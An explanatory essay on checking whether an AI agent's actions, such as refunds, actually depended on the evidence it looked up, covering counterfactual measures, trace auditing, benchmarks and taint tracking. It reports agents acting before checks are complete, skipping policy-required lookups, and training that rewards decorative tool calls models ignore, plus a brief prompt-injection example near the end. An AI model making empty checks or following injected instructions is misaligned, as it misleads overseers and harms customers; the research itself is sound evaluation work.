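# Verifying That an AI Agent's Action Depended on the Evidence It Gathered

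## What it means for an action to depend on evidence

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can look things up and operate other programs as well as write text. Companies use agents to answer customers, edit code and handle payments. Actions that change things outside the agent, such as sending money, deleting a file or emailing someone, are *consequential actions*. People who build agents usually want a *verification step* before such an action, meaning a lookup or a test to find out whether the condition for the action holds. Even when the record of an agent's work shows a check followed by an action, the check may have had no influence on the action.

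### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the *harness*, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request to call a tool, for instance to run a command. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. What a tool returns is called an *observation*.

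Codex sends each request as a self-contained package, so the model receives only what the harness put in the prompt. The model can only request an action, which the harness then carries out or blocks.

A *trace* is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and observations. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world afterwards. For example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. Outcomes are easy to check against a database, but there is no equivalent record of whether one step in a trace influenced another.

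### Four claims about one lookup

Suppose a customer of an online shop writes that her card shows two charges of $49.99 for one order, and asks for the second one back. Call it charge C2. The agent fetches the record of C2, whose status field reads "duplicate", and then issues the refund. (The example adapts one from Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, whose benchmark, SafeActBench, tests whether agents establish the required facts before they act.) Someone who reads the trace might have any of four claims in mind:

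1. The lookup came before the refund.
2. Its result was available to the model when the model requested the refund.
3. The result supported the refund, in the sense of justifying it.
4. The refund depended on the result.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

A lookup can run before an action without its result being available to the model when it chooses that action. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a study of agents that read long simulator reports, describes two ways for a harness to handle long output. It can paste the text into the prompt, cut to a fixed length, or save the text to a file that the agent has to search. Either way, the line containing the status may never reach the model. A detail can also be lost after it reaches the model. When a Codex conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the earlier items with a smaller set that stands in for them,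 which may leave out a detail from an early record. Some models can also request several tools in one response. If the lookup and the refund are both in that response, the harness may well run the lookup first, but the model wrote the refund request before any result existed.

In the next case, the result is available but does not support the refund. In the version that Lin and colleagues discuss, the agent reads the record of charge C1 and refunds C2. The amounts match, but C1's record does not establish that C2 is a duplicate or that the shop may refund it. C2 may be a duplicate and the payment system may accept the request, so the refund could still be correct even though the agent had no evidence for it.

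The gap between support and dependence is the hardest to see because nothing in the trace looks wrong. The agent can fetch the right record, find the status "duplicate", and issue a refund that it would have issued whatever the status was. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this could happen. A customer asks only for news of a late parcel, but the agent issues a refund, which the paper traces to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. If the same memory caused the refund in the duplicate-charge case, the refund would look correct even though the agent hadn't used the record.

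Agents often leave relevant information unused. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) examined 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents with memory systems attached, and had an AI judge follow each delivered entry through the rest of the run. The judge classified between 51% and 80% of the relevant entries as unused, depending on the system. It based these verdicts on reading the traces, and the study did not re-run the agents to test them. The paper warns that an action matching a delivered entry does not show that the agent used the entry, because the agent may have already had the same information or planned the action before the entry arrived.

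Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, took thousands of moments in the middle of agent tasks and asked each of eighteen systems, in separate questions, what the facts were and what the next action should be. For the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong actions came where the system had answered every factual question correctly. When a system got at least one fact wrong, its action was still right in 62–70% of cases. So a correct refund is poor evidence that the model read the record correctly, let alone that its action depended on the record.

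Researchers who study citations encountered the same problem earlier. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. These conditions correspond closely to availability, support and dependence. In their example, a model knows from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes so, and then attaches a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document had no effect on the answer. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were of this kind.

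An action can depend on evidence that doesn't support it. For example, reading C1's record might cause the model to refund C2. The refund would then depend on the lookup, even though nothing in the lookup supported it. Establishing that a check served its purpose therefore requires showing both dependence and support.

### Putting a number on dependence

Write *h* for the history up to the lookup result: the instructions, the customer's message, any earlier steps. Write *e* for the result that the tool actually returned and *e′* for some altered result. Then the dependence of the refund on the result is

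P(refund | h, e) − P(refund | h, e′)

where each term is the chance that the agent, running onward from that point, goes on to issue the refund. Everything before the result stays as it was. Everything after it, the model produces afresh.

The choice to keep *h* fixed follows the philosopher David Lewis, whose account of causation is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Lewis rules out reasoning backwards from an event to its own causes, such as arguing that if C2 had not been a duplicate, the customer might never have complained and so would not have got a refund. To isolate what the record contributed, the complaint stays fixed and only the record changes. For chancy events, Lewis says that one event depends on another if its chance would have been much lower without the other. The formula replaces "much lower" with a number.

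Suppose an agent issues the refund in 95 of 100 runs when the status is "duplicate" and in 90 of 100 when it is "not a duplicate". The dependence is 5 percentage points. The agent does the lookup every time and in the right order, and the record supports all 95 refunds in the "duplicate" runs, but the agent would also refund 90% of customers who were owed nothing.

The answer is always relative to *e′*, and there are at least three reasonable ways to choose it. One can remove the record, so that the tool returns an error. One can make it neutral, with the amount and date present and no status. Or one can contradict it. The table gives invented refund rates for three agents (refunds per 100 runs), the one just described and two others:

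| Lookup result | Barely reacts to the record | Refunds unless the status is negative | Refunds only if the status is positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Duplicate" | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Neutral record | 94 | 94 | 12 |
| Record removed | 93 | 93 | 8 |
| "Not a duplicate" | 90 | 2 | 2 |

If we only removed the record, we would measure a dependence of 2 points both for the agent that barely reacts and for the agent that refunds unless the status is negative. Contradicting the record separates them, because the dependence is then 5 points for the first agent and 93 for the second. But we would also need to test a missing or neutral record to distinguish an agent that refunds by default from one that waits for proof.

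Real agents also respond differently to the two changes. Lin and colleagues found that withholding one decisive record lowered the rate of action by 37 to 45 percentage points across three agents, while contradicting a record lowered it by 55 to 70 points. The contradicted set was smaller, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Every alteration also does more than remove information. An error message adds information of its own, and may prompt the agent to search again or question the customer. A record that its writer considers neutral may not be neutral to the agent.

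### Checks that confirm, and checks that backfire

The agent in the table that refunds unless the status is negative may be a good agent. If nearly every customer who reports a double charge is right, the complaint alone makes a refund the sensible default, and the lookup is there to catch the exceptions. When the record confirms the complaint, the agent takes the same action it would have taken without the lookup, as usually happens with a working safety check.

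Even if the agent had already planned the refund before it looked anything up, the lookup may still have worked as a safeguard. To find out, one has to test whether the agent would still have issued the refund if the record had contradicted the grounds for it. Testing whether the agent would have issued the refund without looking shows only whether the lookup supplied the motive.

Dependence can also run in the wrong direction. Suppose an agent issues a refund in 60 of 100 runs when the status reads "duplicate" and in 80 of 100 when it reads "not a duplicate". The formula gives −20. Perhaps the negative status makes an angry reply likely, and the model offers the money as a gesture of goodwill. A coding agent that deletes a test file because the test failed would show the same pattern. Judged only by the size of the effect, the refund agent would seem to make better use of its evidence than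 the one with rates of 95 and 90. The effect must also have the right sign, because a check meant to permit an action should make that action more likely when it passes than when it fails.

### One run and a tendency over many

Everything so far concerns rates. A customer, an auditor or a court is more likely to care about a single refund, and rates do not show whether that refund depended on the evidence.

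This is because a language model normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, so the same agent with the same prompt can behave differently each time. The earlier agent issued a refund in 95 of 100 runs when the status was "duplicate" and in 90 of 100 when it was "not a duplicate". We treat these rates as exact here, although with only a hundred real runs of each kind, luck alone could produce a gap that small. If we could replay each run with the same random draws and change only the status, every run would have two definite outcomes, one for each status. In at least 5 runs in 100, the refund must happen with "duplicate" and not with "not a duplicate", because the rates differ by 5. There can be at most 10 such runs, because only 10 in 100 end without a refund when the status is "not a duplicate". So between 5 and 10 of the 95 refunds depended on the record, but we can't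 tell from the rates exactly how many or which ones.

An average effect of zero can hide dependence in particular runs. If both rates were 90 in 100, the formula would give zero, but up to 10 runs in 100 could still switch from refund to no refund when the status changed, as long as an equal number switched the other way.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction precise. Changing something and sampling again produces a new, unrelated run, so finding out what the original run would have been requires holding its randomness fixed. In the paper's description of sampling, the model scores each candidate for the next piece of text, a random number from the Gumbel distribution is added to each score, and the candidate with the highest total is chosen. Given a text the model produced, one can work back to random numbers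 consistent with it and reuse them under changed conditions. The paper's experiments changed the model itself, but the method would work equally well for a changed record.

The paper acknowledges that other descriptions of the draw give exactly the same rates but different answers about what an individual run would have done. The answer for a single run therefore depends partly on a modelling choice that re-running cannot test.

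There are also practical obstacles to exact replay. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a system for assigning responsibility when groups of agents cause harm, achieves it only where the operator controls the model's weights, runs the model deterministically and fixes the environment's random seeds. For models that a company hosts behind an interface, it uses repeated replays and a confidence interval instead. Most refund agents would run on hosted models, so most of the evidence anyone can gather about them shows only how they tend to behave.

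### Redundant records

Suppose the agent reads two records before it refunds C2. The payment processor's record has the status "duplicate", and the shop's own order log shows one order with two charges. Either record would have been enough to justify the refund. In a hypothetical test, the agent refunds C2 in 95 of 100 runs with both records, 95 with either one alone, and 10 with neither. Removing one record at a time doesn't change the refund rate, so each record gets a dependence of zero, even though removing both lowers the rate by 85 points.

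This is *overdetermination*, in which two or more causes are each sufficient for an outcome, so removing one changes nothing. Any method that scores evidence by deleting one piece at a time fails in this case. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that all give the same perfect answer, which is worth 14 points whether one agent gives it or all three do. Deleting any one agent leaves the score at 14, so each gets zero credit even though the answer came from them. The Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds across every order in which the agents could join, splits the 14 points equally. Such redundancy is probably common in customer service, if only because the customer's message often states the same fact as the record.

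A related case is *preemption*, where one cause produces an effect that a second cause would otherwise have produced. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one assassin shoots a dictator, and another, who would have fired otherwise, sees this and holds back. The dictator would have died without the first assassin's shot, but that shot still killed him. The same thing happens with an agent that opens the order log only when the processor's record is missing. If the processor's record is deleted in a re-run, the agent turns to the log and issues the refund anyway, which makes the record look irrelevant to the original run.

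*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses a remedy from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern: hold some of the other facts at their actual values while changing the candidate cause. In the original run, the order log stayed closed. If it is kept closed and the processor's record is deleted, the agent no longer issues the refund. With overdetermination, the agent read both records, so there is no such fact to hold fixed and both records have to be changed together. Du and Chen turn this into a grade, which is one divided by the total number of facts changed or held fixed. Two commands that were each sufficient for an accident get a grade of one half each. The search for these combinations quickly becomes harder because the number of possible combinations doubles with every record added.

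### Having a reason and acting for it

Philosophers draw a similar, older distinction using the *basing relation*, the link between a belief or action and the reason for which someone holds or does it. In Blake-Turner's *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons*, a man brings an umbrella on a rainy day because it goes with his outfit. The rain is a reason to bring it, but it isn't why he does. Donald Davidson argued in 1963, in a passage discussed in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, that to act for a reason, the reason must also cause the action. On that view, support resembles having a reason, and dependence resembles acting for it. The match is imperfect, because a reason can cause an action in the wrong way. Blake-Turner's Diana drafts a furious email that she does not mean to send, and the thought of how good sending it would feel makes her finger tremble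 and click the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* surveys several attempts to exclude such cases, none of them settled. The same problem can arise with an agent. If C2's record is so long that it pushes the shop's refund policy out of the prompt, the agent may refund because the policy is gone. Deleting the record would bring the policy back and stop the refund, so the formula would show strong dependence even though the status field had no influence. Changing only the status, while keeping the record the same length, would reveal this.

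## What a record of the agent's steps can show

The harness has to keep the agent's history anyway, so saving a trace takes almost no extra work. For a refund issued months ago, the trace may be the only evidence left.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists what a trace can contain: instructions, search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, reads and writes to memory, messages between agents, intermediate claims and the final response. It proposes arranging these in a graph, using different kinds of link to show that one item supports another and that one step caused another.

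The harness can record some of these links directly. For example, it runs the lookup, so it can record that the lookup returned C2's record. But any effect of that record on the refund decision occurred inside the model, so someone has to infer it afterwards. When the status is "duplicate", an agent that barely reacts to the record can leave exactly the same trace as an agent that refunds only when the status is positive.

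### Proof that nobody altered the trace

In a dispute, people also need to know that nobody has edited the trace. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a format for showing this. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and has no formal standing there.

For each action, the operator's software writes a record with the name of the tool, a hash of the arguments, a hash of the result and the decision taken. A hash is a short string computed from data, and changing even one character of the data changes the hash. Each record also includes the hash of the previous record, and the operator signs each record with a private key. If someone later changes the stored lookup result from "not a duplicate" to "duplicate", the result no longer matches its hash. If they replace the hash as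 well, the signature check fails, and if they delete the record, the next one contains the hash of a missing record. Anyone with the records and the operator's public key can run these checks.

The draft acknowledges several limits. A valid chain doesn't show which model or prompt produced the action, or that the action was correct. The operator signs its own records, so it can record something false at the start and sign it. It can also keep two contradictory chains and show them to different people, unless it deposits hashes in a public log as it goes. The timestamps are the operator's own claims, although the chain fixes the order in which the operator says things happened.

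One field in the format is meant to link an action to its earlier authorization. In the reference implementation, this field holds the record's own hash, so it refers to nothing earlier. Even a working link would prove only that someone had authorized the same request. An agent that refunds 90% of customers who are owed nothing would still produce a valid chain that includes every lookup.

Few systems seem to go even this far, since Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the work they surveyed.

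### Checking whether the evidence supported the action

If the trace is trustworthy, a reviewer can check whether the evidence in it justified the action. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a project there that does this for research reports written by agents. A language model compares each cited claim with its source and records a verdict in an audit trail. The project calls one of its tests "faithfulness", but that test checks whether the source supports the claim, not whether the agent used the source.

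Other judges read whole traces. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025), one judge checks that each step has a basis in what came before, and another checks, among other things, that the agent read its tool outputs correctly. Together with several more, they found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked in a set of 59 traces, while a single general-purpose judge found at most 154. This measures how well the judges find errors that a person can find by reading. If an agent reads the right record correctly and then issues a refund it would have issued regardless of the record, the trace contains no error for a person or a judge to mark.

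Lin and colleagues do not use judges. Their benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in six areas, including customer service, legal and financial work, and healthcare. In 86 cases, the agent only has to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In 175, it should investigate and then take no action. In 131, it should take exactly one action. In the remaining 264, it should take several, and later actions often depend on results from earlier ones. Cases that involve investigation require about six or seven specific lookups on average.

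Each action *a* has a list of requirements, R(a), which the agent never sees. The benchmark's rule is

Supported(a) ⟺ every requirement r in R(a) is established before a

A component called the Evidence Ledger stores each fact the agent has established, along with the tool call that produced it and the thing it describes. Before refunding C2, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that the shop can currently refund it, and that the amount is right. If the agent reads C1's record instead, the Ledger gains a fact about C1, but all three requirements for C2 remain unmet, so a refund at that point counts as premature. Out-of-date evidence doesn't satisfy the requirements either.

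An ordinary program then replays the trace and checks the evidence, the order of steps, the tool, the target and the exact arguments. It ignores any reasoning the model wrote. Human reviewers examined 300 of its verdicts on whether an action had support and overturned five. The program rejected all 50 test traces in which the researchers had swapped in evidence about the wrong thing or from the wrong time.

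People still have to judge what an action requires. In a sample of 120 cases, two annotators agreed 96% of the time on whether the evidence supported the action, but only 87% of the time on whether it established a particular requirement.

The researchers ran each of five models in two harnesses, one associated with the model's family and a simple shared one called Inspect. The table shows the results as percentages. "Exact success", measured across all 656 cases, means that the agent met every condition of a case. The last two columns cover the 131 single-action cases and include only runs in which the agent attempted an action. The first of these columns shows how often the agent made its first attempt before completing the required investigation. The second shows how often the agent succeeded when it made its first attempt afterwards.

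| Model | Harness | Exact success | Acted before evidence was complete | Success once evidence was complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 67.2 | 38.8 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Inspect | 63.4 | 43.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 65.4 | 45.8 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspect | 61.0 | 50.4 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 63.0 | 38.9 | 100.0 |
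| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Inspect | 57.5 | 39.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 66.0 | 37.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Inspect | 63.9 | 37.0 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 37.7 | 66.9 | 97.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | Inspect | 41.0 | 46.3 | 93.2 |

These agents acted too early in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they attempted an action. Poor judgement of evidence doesn't seem to be the main reason. When three configurations received all the evidence and a proposed action for 100 of the single-action cases, 95% to 99% of their verdicts were correct. When they had to collect the evidence and construct the action themselves, they succeeded in only 28% to 52% of the same cases.

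An agent can act prematurely less often and still fail about as often overall. When GLM-5.2 was switched from ZCode to Inspect, the share of single-action runs that failed because it acted too early fell from 66% to 29%. But the share that failed because it never acted rose from 1% to 37%, so the total hardly changed.

High scores in the table's last column may not mean that agents used the evidence, because acting was correct in every single-action case. An agent that ran all the lookups, ignored the results and took the obvious action would also score close to 100%. The cases where the agent should do nothing are more informative. The published rates imply that agents attempted an action in at most 18% of those runs, so they do distinguish the two groups of cases somehow. But they may not be using the required evidence to do so, because the two groups are different tasks with different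 instructions, and in 22% to 63% of the do-nothing runs the agent stopped before it had finished investigating.

Lin and colleagues also caution that observations show what information was available and the trace shows what the agent did, but "neither establishes what the model internally relied on". To learn more about that, they had to withhold or contradict records and rerun the agents.

### When the required check is missing

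Some runs end correctly even though the agent skipped a check that company policy required. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer asks to cancel and says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels without opening the reservation. If she told the truth, the final state of the database is correct, and a test that checks only the database passes the agent. In another example, a clinic's customer mentions in passing that he is a Gold member, which affects his price, and virtually every agent accepts this without checking.

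The detector builds on ToolGuard, which converts written policies into short programs called guards. A guard normally runs just before an action and looks up the information it needs to decide whether policy allows the action. The detector instead runs the guards on finished traces. Whenever a guard requests a lookup, the detector searches the earlier part of the trace for that lookup or another that would have returned the same information. If it finds neither, and the run ended in the correct state, the run counts as a near miss.

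In the study, six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times. Among runs that changed something in the database, the near-miss rate ranged from 8.4% for Qwen2.5-72b to 17.3% for GPT5-chat. In the most common near miss, the agent moved a customer to a new flight without checking that the flight was available. Agents also charged the payment method on the old reservation without checking that the payment method was still valid.

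These rates depend on how accurate the detector is. A language model wrote the detector's search code, and the researchers checked two versions against human labels on about 400 runs. Code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly and gave a near-miss rate of 7%. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also caught every real near miss, but more than half of its alarms were false, and it would have put the rate at 17% to 20%.

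*PolicyGuide* (2026) reports higher figures because it counts individual actions instead of whole runs. In successful runs by a standard agent, 25.4% of the actions that changed airline data and 47.6% of those that changed retail data lacked a required lookup. PolicyGuide, which guides agents through the whole workflow, lowered these rates to 15.6% and 34.7%.

A missing lookup proves more than one that is present. If the booking date never entered the prompt, the cancellation can't have depended on it, although it may well have depended on what the customer said about the date. A single trace can establish this if it includes everything the model received. If the trace does contain the lookup, it passes the detector whether or not the agent used the result.

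### How training can produce empty checks

If training rewards the presence of a tool call, an agent can learn to make calls that contribute nothing. The best evidence for this comes from models that answer questions about large images and can call a tool to crop and enlarge part of the picture. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained one with this reward:

R = R_acc + R_format + 𝟙[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

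R_acc rewards a correct answer and R_format penalizes badly structured output. The symbol 𝟙[R_acc > 0] equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the model gets the bonus R_tool only when it answers correctly and has made at least one crop.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correct answer earns 1 and the bonus for cropping is 0.5. The model is asked the colour of a distant car, which it can already tell from the full picture. A correct answer earns 1 without cropping and 1.5 after cropping either the car or a patch of sky. The training method samples several attempts at the same question and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely, so it reinforces the crop of the sky as strongly as the crop of the car. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes such tool calls as decorative.

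Correct answers from models whose image crops miss the relevant object appear to be common. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) took the questions that two image-cropping models had answered correctly and used another model to check whether any of the crops showed the object in question. The checking model found the object in 57% of cases for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. *FaithEyes* also cites *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), where corrupting the visual evidence left the answers nearly unchanged.

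Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, found that three of these models called tools on more than 94% of questions, yet having the tools raised their accuracy by at most 3.0 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. The researchers then repeated the DeepEyes training and tested the model at points along the way. Its accuracy without tools on one benchmark rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, the rate at which it claimed to see the object in a crop that did not contain it rose from 51.7% to 100%.

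Their explanation is that the model gradually learned to answer without the crops, so training no longer gave it any reason to look at them. They call this a hypothesis. It led them to train a new model only on questions where the correct crop still helped:

accuracy with the crop − accuracy without it ≥ δ

where δ is a minimum improvement, and they re-measured both accuracies as the model changed. This is close to the measure of dependence in the previous section, with the crop as the evidence and a correct answer as the outcome. The new model correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, against 50.0% for DeepEyes. The researchers also changed the reward and added unanswerable questions, so the selection rule may not deserve all the credit.

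*FaithEyes* changes the reward more directly, by adding a bonus scaled by the share of the model's tool calls that ran properly and returned a helpful image. The model itself classifies whether each image is helpful. Removing this scaling lowered the share of correct answers with at least one helpful image from 86.7% to 75.5% on one benchmark and from 53.1% to 9.8% on another.

An image counts as helpful if it shows what the question asks about, but the model may not have used it. Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with a reward for crops containing relevant evidence. Yet when Zhao and colleagues gave it crops that contained the relevant object, it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of them. *FaithEyes* also reports how much attention its model gave each image while answering, which is the weight that the model's internal calculations assigned to that part of the prompt. Helpful images received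 more attention than unhelpful ones, but all images received far less than the text, and Wang and colleagues caution that attention is only a correlational proxy for reliance.

These studies tested small models that answer questions about pictures, not agents that issue refunds, but the incentive isn't specific to pictures. If training rewarded an agent for the correct refund decision plus any lookup at all, an agent that could usually guess the decision from the customer's message would have the same incentive to run the lookup and ignore the result, and its traces would still look very good.

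### Values the agent could not have guessed

A single trace does prove dependence in one situation. Suppose the agent refunds C2, the payment system returns a new refund identifier, and the agent emails that identifier to the customer. SafeActBench has many cases like this. In Lin and colleagues' example, the notification has to use R42, the identifier that this particular refund returned.

An agent might guess an identifier as short as R42. But suppose the identifier has ten random characters, each a digit or one of 26 letters. A correct guess is then very unlikely, because there are 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. The payment system created the identifier after the agent requested the refund, so it can't have been in the model's training data or in the customer's message. If it appears in the email, the agent got it from the payment system's response.

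We can write this in the same form as before. Let *v* be the identifier, *e* the actual response, and *e′* the same response with a different random identifier. The dependence is

P(email contains v | h, e) − P(email contains v | h, e′)

The second term is at most about 1 in 3.7 quadrillion for any model, because under *e′* the agent could produce *v* only by luck. We therefore know the answer without running the agent again. This conclusion also applies to this particular email, whereas refund rates could show only how the agent tends to behave.

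This method works only if the value could have come from a single place. The amount $49.99 doesn't qualify because it appears in the customer's message, in C1's record and in C2's, so we can't tell from the refund request which one the agent used. The trace must also include everything that entered the prompt, such as stored memories. If the harness fills in identifiers automatically, the copying happens outside the model and isn't evidence of what the model did. Where these conditions hold, the method is widely usable. The multi-action cases in SafeActBench, for example, contain 478 places where an action has to include a value returned by an earlier one. Software can track such values automatically with taint labels, tags that travel with the data.

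The proof covers only the value, however. In the refund example, if the customer didn't know the identifier of the second charge, the agent had to find it in the record. If the refund request contains that identifier, the lookup determined which charge the agent refunded. But the agent looked up the record to check the status, which doesn't appear in the request. The agent from the previous section that barely reacts to the record could still copy the identifier perfectly every time. The record would then fully determine which charge the agent refunds, but change the probability that it issues a refund by only 5 percentage points.

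Some parts of an action can reveal more than others about whether the agent used the evidence. A random ten-character identifier carries about 52 bits of information, so matching it by chance is practically impossible. The decision whether to refund carries at most one bit, and an agent that always refunds will match the status "duplicate" every time, even if it never checked the status.

More traces help when the status varies independently of the other information available to the agent. Suppose a coin flip decides the status in each of 20 cases, with everything else left alone, and the agent refunds exactly the customers whose status is "duplicate". An agent that ignored the status would have a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of matching all 20. In ordinary business, the status isn't assigned at random. Customers who are wrong about a double charge may describe it differently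 or have a different order history, so an agent could get all 20 decisions right from those clues without using the status.

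## What taint tracking can show

A text search of the trace can follow a refund identifier from the payment system's response into an email. It fails once the model paraphrases, and it doesn't help with a fact such as the status of charge C2, which may decide whether the refund happens but never appears in the refund request. In *taint tracking*, the harness instead labels a piece of data with its source and passes that label on to whatever is computed from the data.

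*A Practical Approach for Dynamic Taint Tracking with Control-Flow Relationships* (Hough and Bell, 2021) says taint tracking is traditionally used to keep private data out of a program's public outputs and to catch untrusted input before it reaches a sensitive part of the program. The point where tracked data enters is the *source*, and the sensitive operation is the *sink*. In the refund example, the source is the lookup that returns C2's record and the sink is the refund request. A security engineer usually wants to keep a source from influencing a sink, but someone checking whether the agent used its evidence hopes to find that influence. Wang and colleagues point out that one research field treats a retrieved passage as evidence while another treats it as a taint source.

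### How labels combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the mathematics that most later systems use. Denning's motivating case was a military computer on which no program, or group of programs working together, may move information from a highly classified file to a less classified one. In the model, each file or variable has a security class. A flow relation lists which classes may flow into which others, and a combining operator, now usually called the *join* and written ⊔, gives the class of anything computed from two inputs.

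For example, a class might be a set of categories such as medical, financial and criminal. A report computed from a medical file and a financial file then has the class {medical, financial}, and may go only to places cleared for both. Denning showed that, under modest assumptions, the classes form a *lattice*, so any two classes have a single lowest class above them both, called their join. It also follows that a sequence of operations is permitted if each operation in it is permitted, so a machine can check a long program one step at a time.

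Denning also assumes that the join doesn't depend on which function combined the values, so the assignments c := a + b and c := a + 0 × b give c the same class, although b can't affect the result in the second. Denning defines a flow as one value affecting another, but a label computed this way shows only that a value took part in the calculation.

### Copying data and deciding with it

When a program copies or transforms data into an output, Denning calls this an *explicit* flow. An *implicit* flow occurs when data only decides which operation takes place. Her example is the statement

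if a = 0 then b := 0

Suppose b starts at 1. If b is 0 afterwards, a must have been 0, and if b is still 1, a was not 0. The program never copies a into b, and in the second case it doesn't assign to b at all, but we can learn something about a from b either way.

An agent that copies an identifier into an email creates an explicit flow. If it issues a refund based on a status, the flow is implicit, because the status determines whether the agent makes the request but doesn't appear in it.

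Denning describes Fenton's Data Mark Machine, an early design for catching implicit flows. When a program enters a conditional statement, the machine adds the class of the condition to a label for the program's current position, and it checks that label before every assignment inside the statement. Fenton proved that this was enough when each variable has a fixed class. Tracking implicit flows is harder when labels change as the program runs. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that if the program skips an assignment, there is no event at which to check or update a label. To label the untouched variable correctly, the tracker would have to know what the program might have done on every path it didn't take.

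One solution is to analyse the program's text before running it, when both branches are visible. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a mechanism that uses such analysis to prove that a program's public results cannot depend on its confidential inputs. A language model has no if-statement to inspect, because any branching it does happens in its network's weights. Many practical taint trackers for ordinary software ignore implicit flows, which makes them much easier to build, but they can miss real influence.

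### What a missing label guarantees

The standard definition of "no influence" is *noninterference*. As Sabelfeld and Myers describe it, a program satisfies noninterference if someone who sees only its public outputs can never distinguish two runs that have the same public inputs but different confidential inputs.

We can write this with the earlier measure of dependence. Let *h* be the history before the lookup and *e* the record it returned. The refund satisfies noninterference with respect to the record if

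P(refund | h, e) = P(refund | h, e′) for every possible e′

so the dependence is zero however one alters the record. A taint tracker is *sound* if it never misses a flow. With a sound tracker, an action that lacks the record's label can't have been influenced by the record. If the action does have the label, there was a route by which the record could have influenced it, but it may not have done so.

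This asymmetry suits security, where an unnecessary label may block a harmless action but a missing one may let an attack through. When checking whether an agent used its evidence, an unnecessary label is the more dangerous mistake, because it can make it look as if the agent used a check that it ignored. A tracker that put every label on every output would be sound, but its labels would not show whether the agent had used any of its evidence.

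Sabelfeld and Myers also note that confidentiality is a property of all a program's possible executions, so watching one of them can't establish it. The same is usually true of dependence. A shop wants its agent's refunds to depend on the charge record, whereas noninterference with respect to that record would mean the agent ignored it completely when issuing refunds.

### How FIDES tracks labels in an agent

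*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, one of the main systems that apply these ideas to agents. FIDES comes from Microsoft and aims to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarize emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails tells the agent to forward a private message to an outsider.

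FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, "trusted" or "untrusted", and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text derived from both. Anything derived from a trusted and an untrusted document is labeled untrusted.

The basic version works as follows:

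1. A tool returns its result with labels attached, either one for the whole result or one for each field.
2. The harness adds the result to the conversation. The conversation's new label is the join of its old label and the result's label.
3. The model reads the conversation and requests an action. The harness gives this request the label of the whole conversation.
4. The harness checks the request against a policy. A consequential action must have a trusted label, and an action that sends data out is allowed only if every recipient may read that data.
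5. If the request passes, the harness executes it and labels the result with the join of the labels on the request, its arguments and any data the tool may have read. If the request fails, the harness blocks it.

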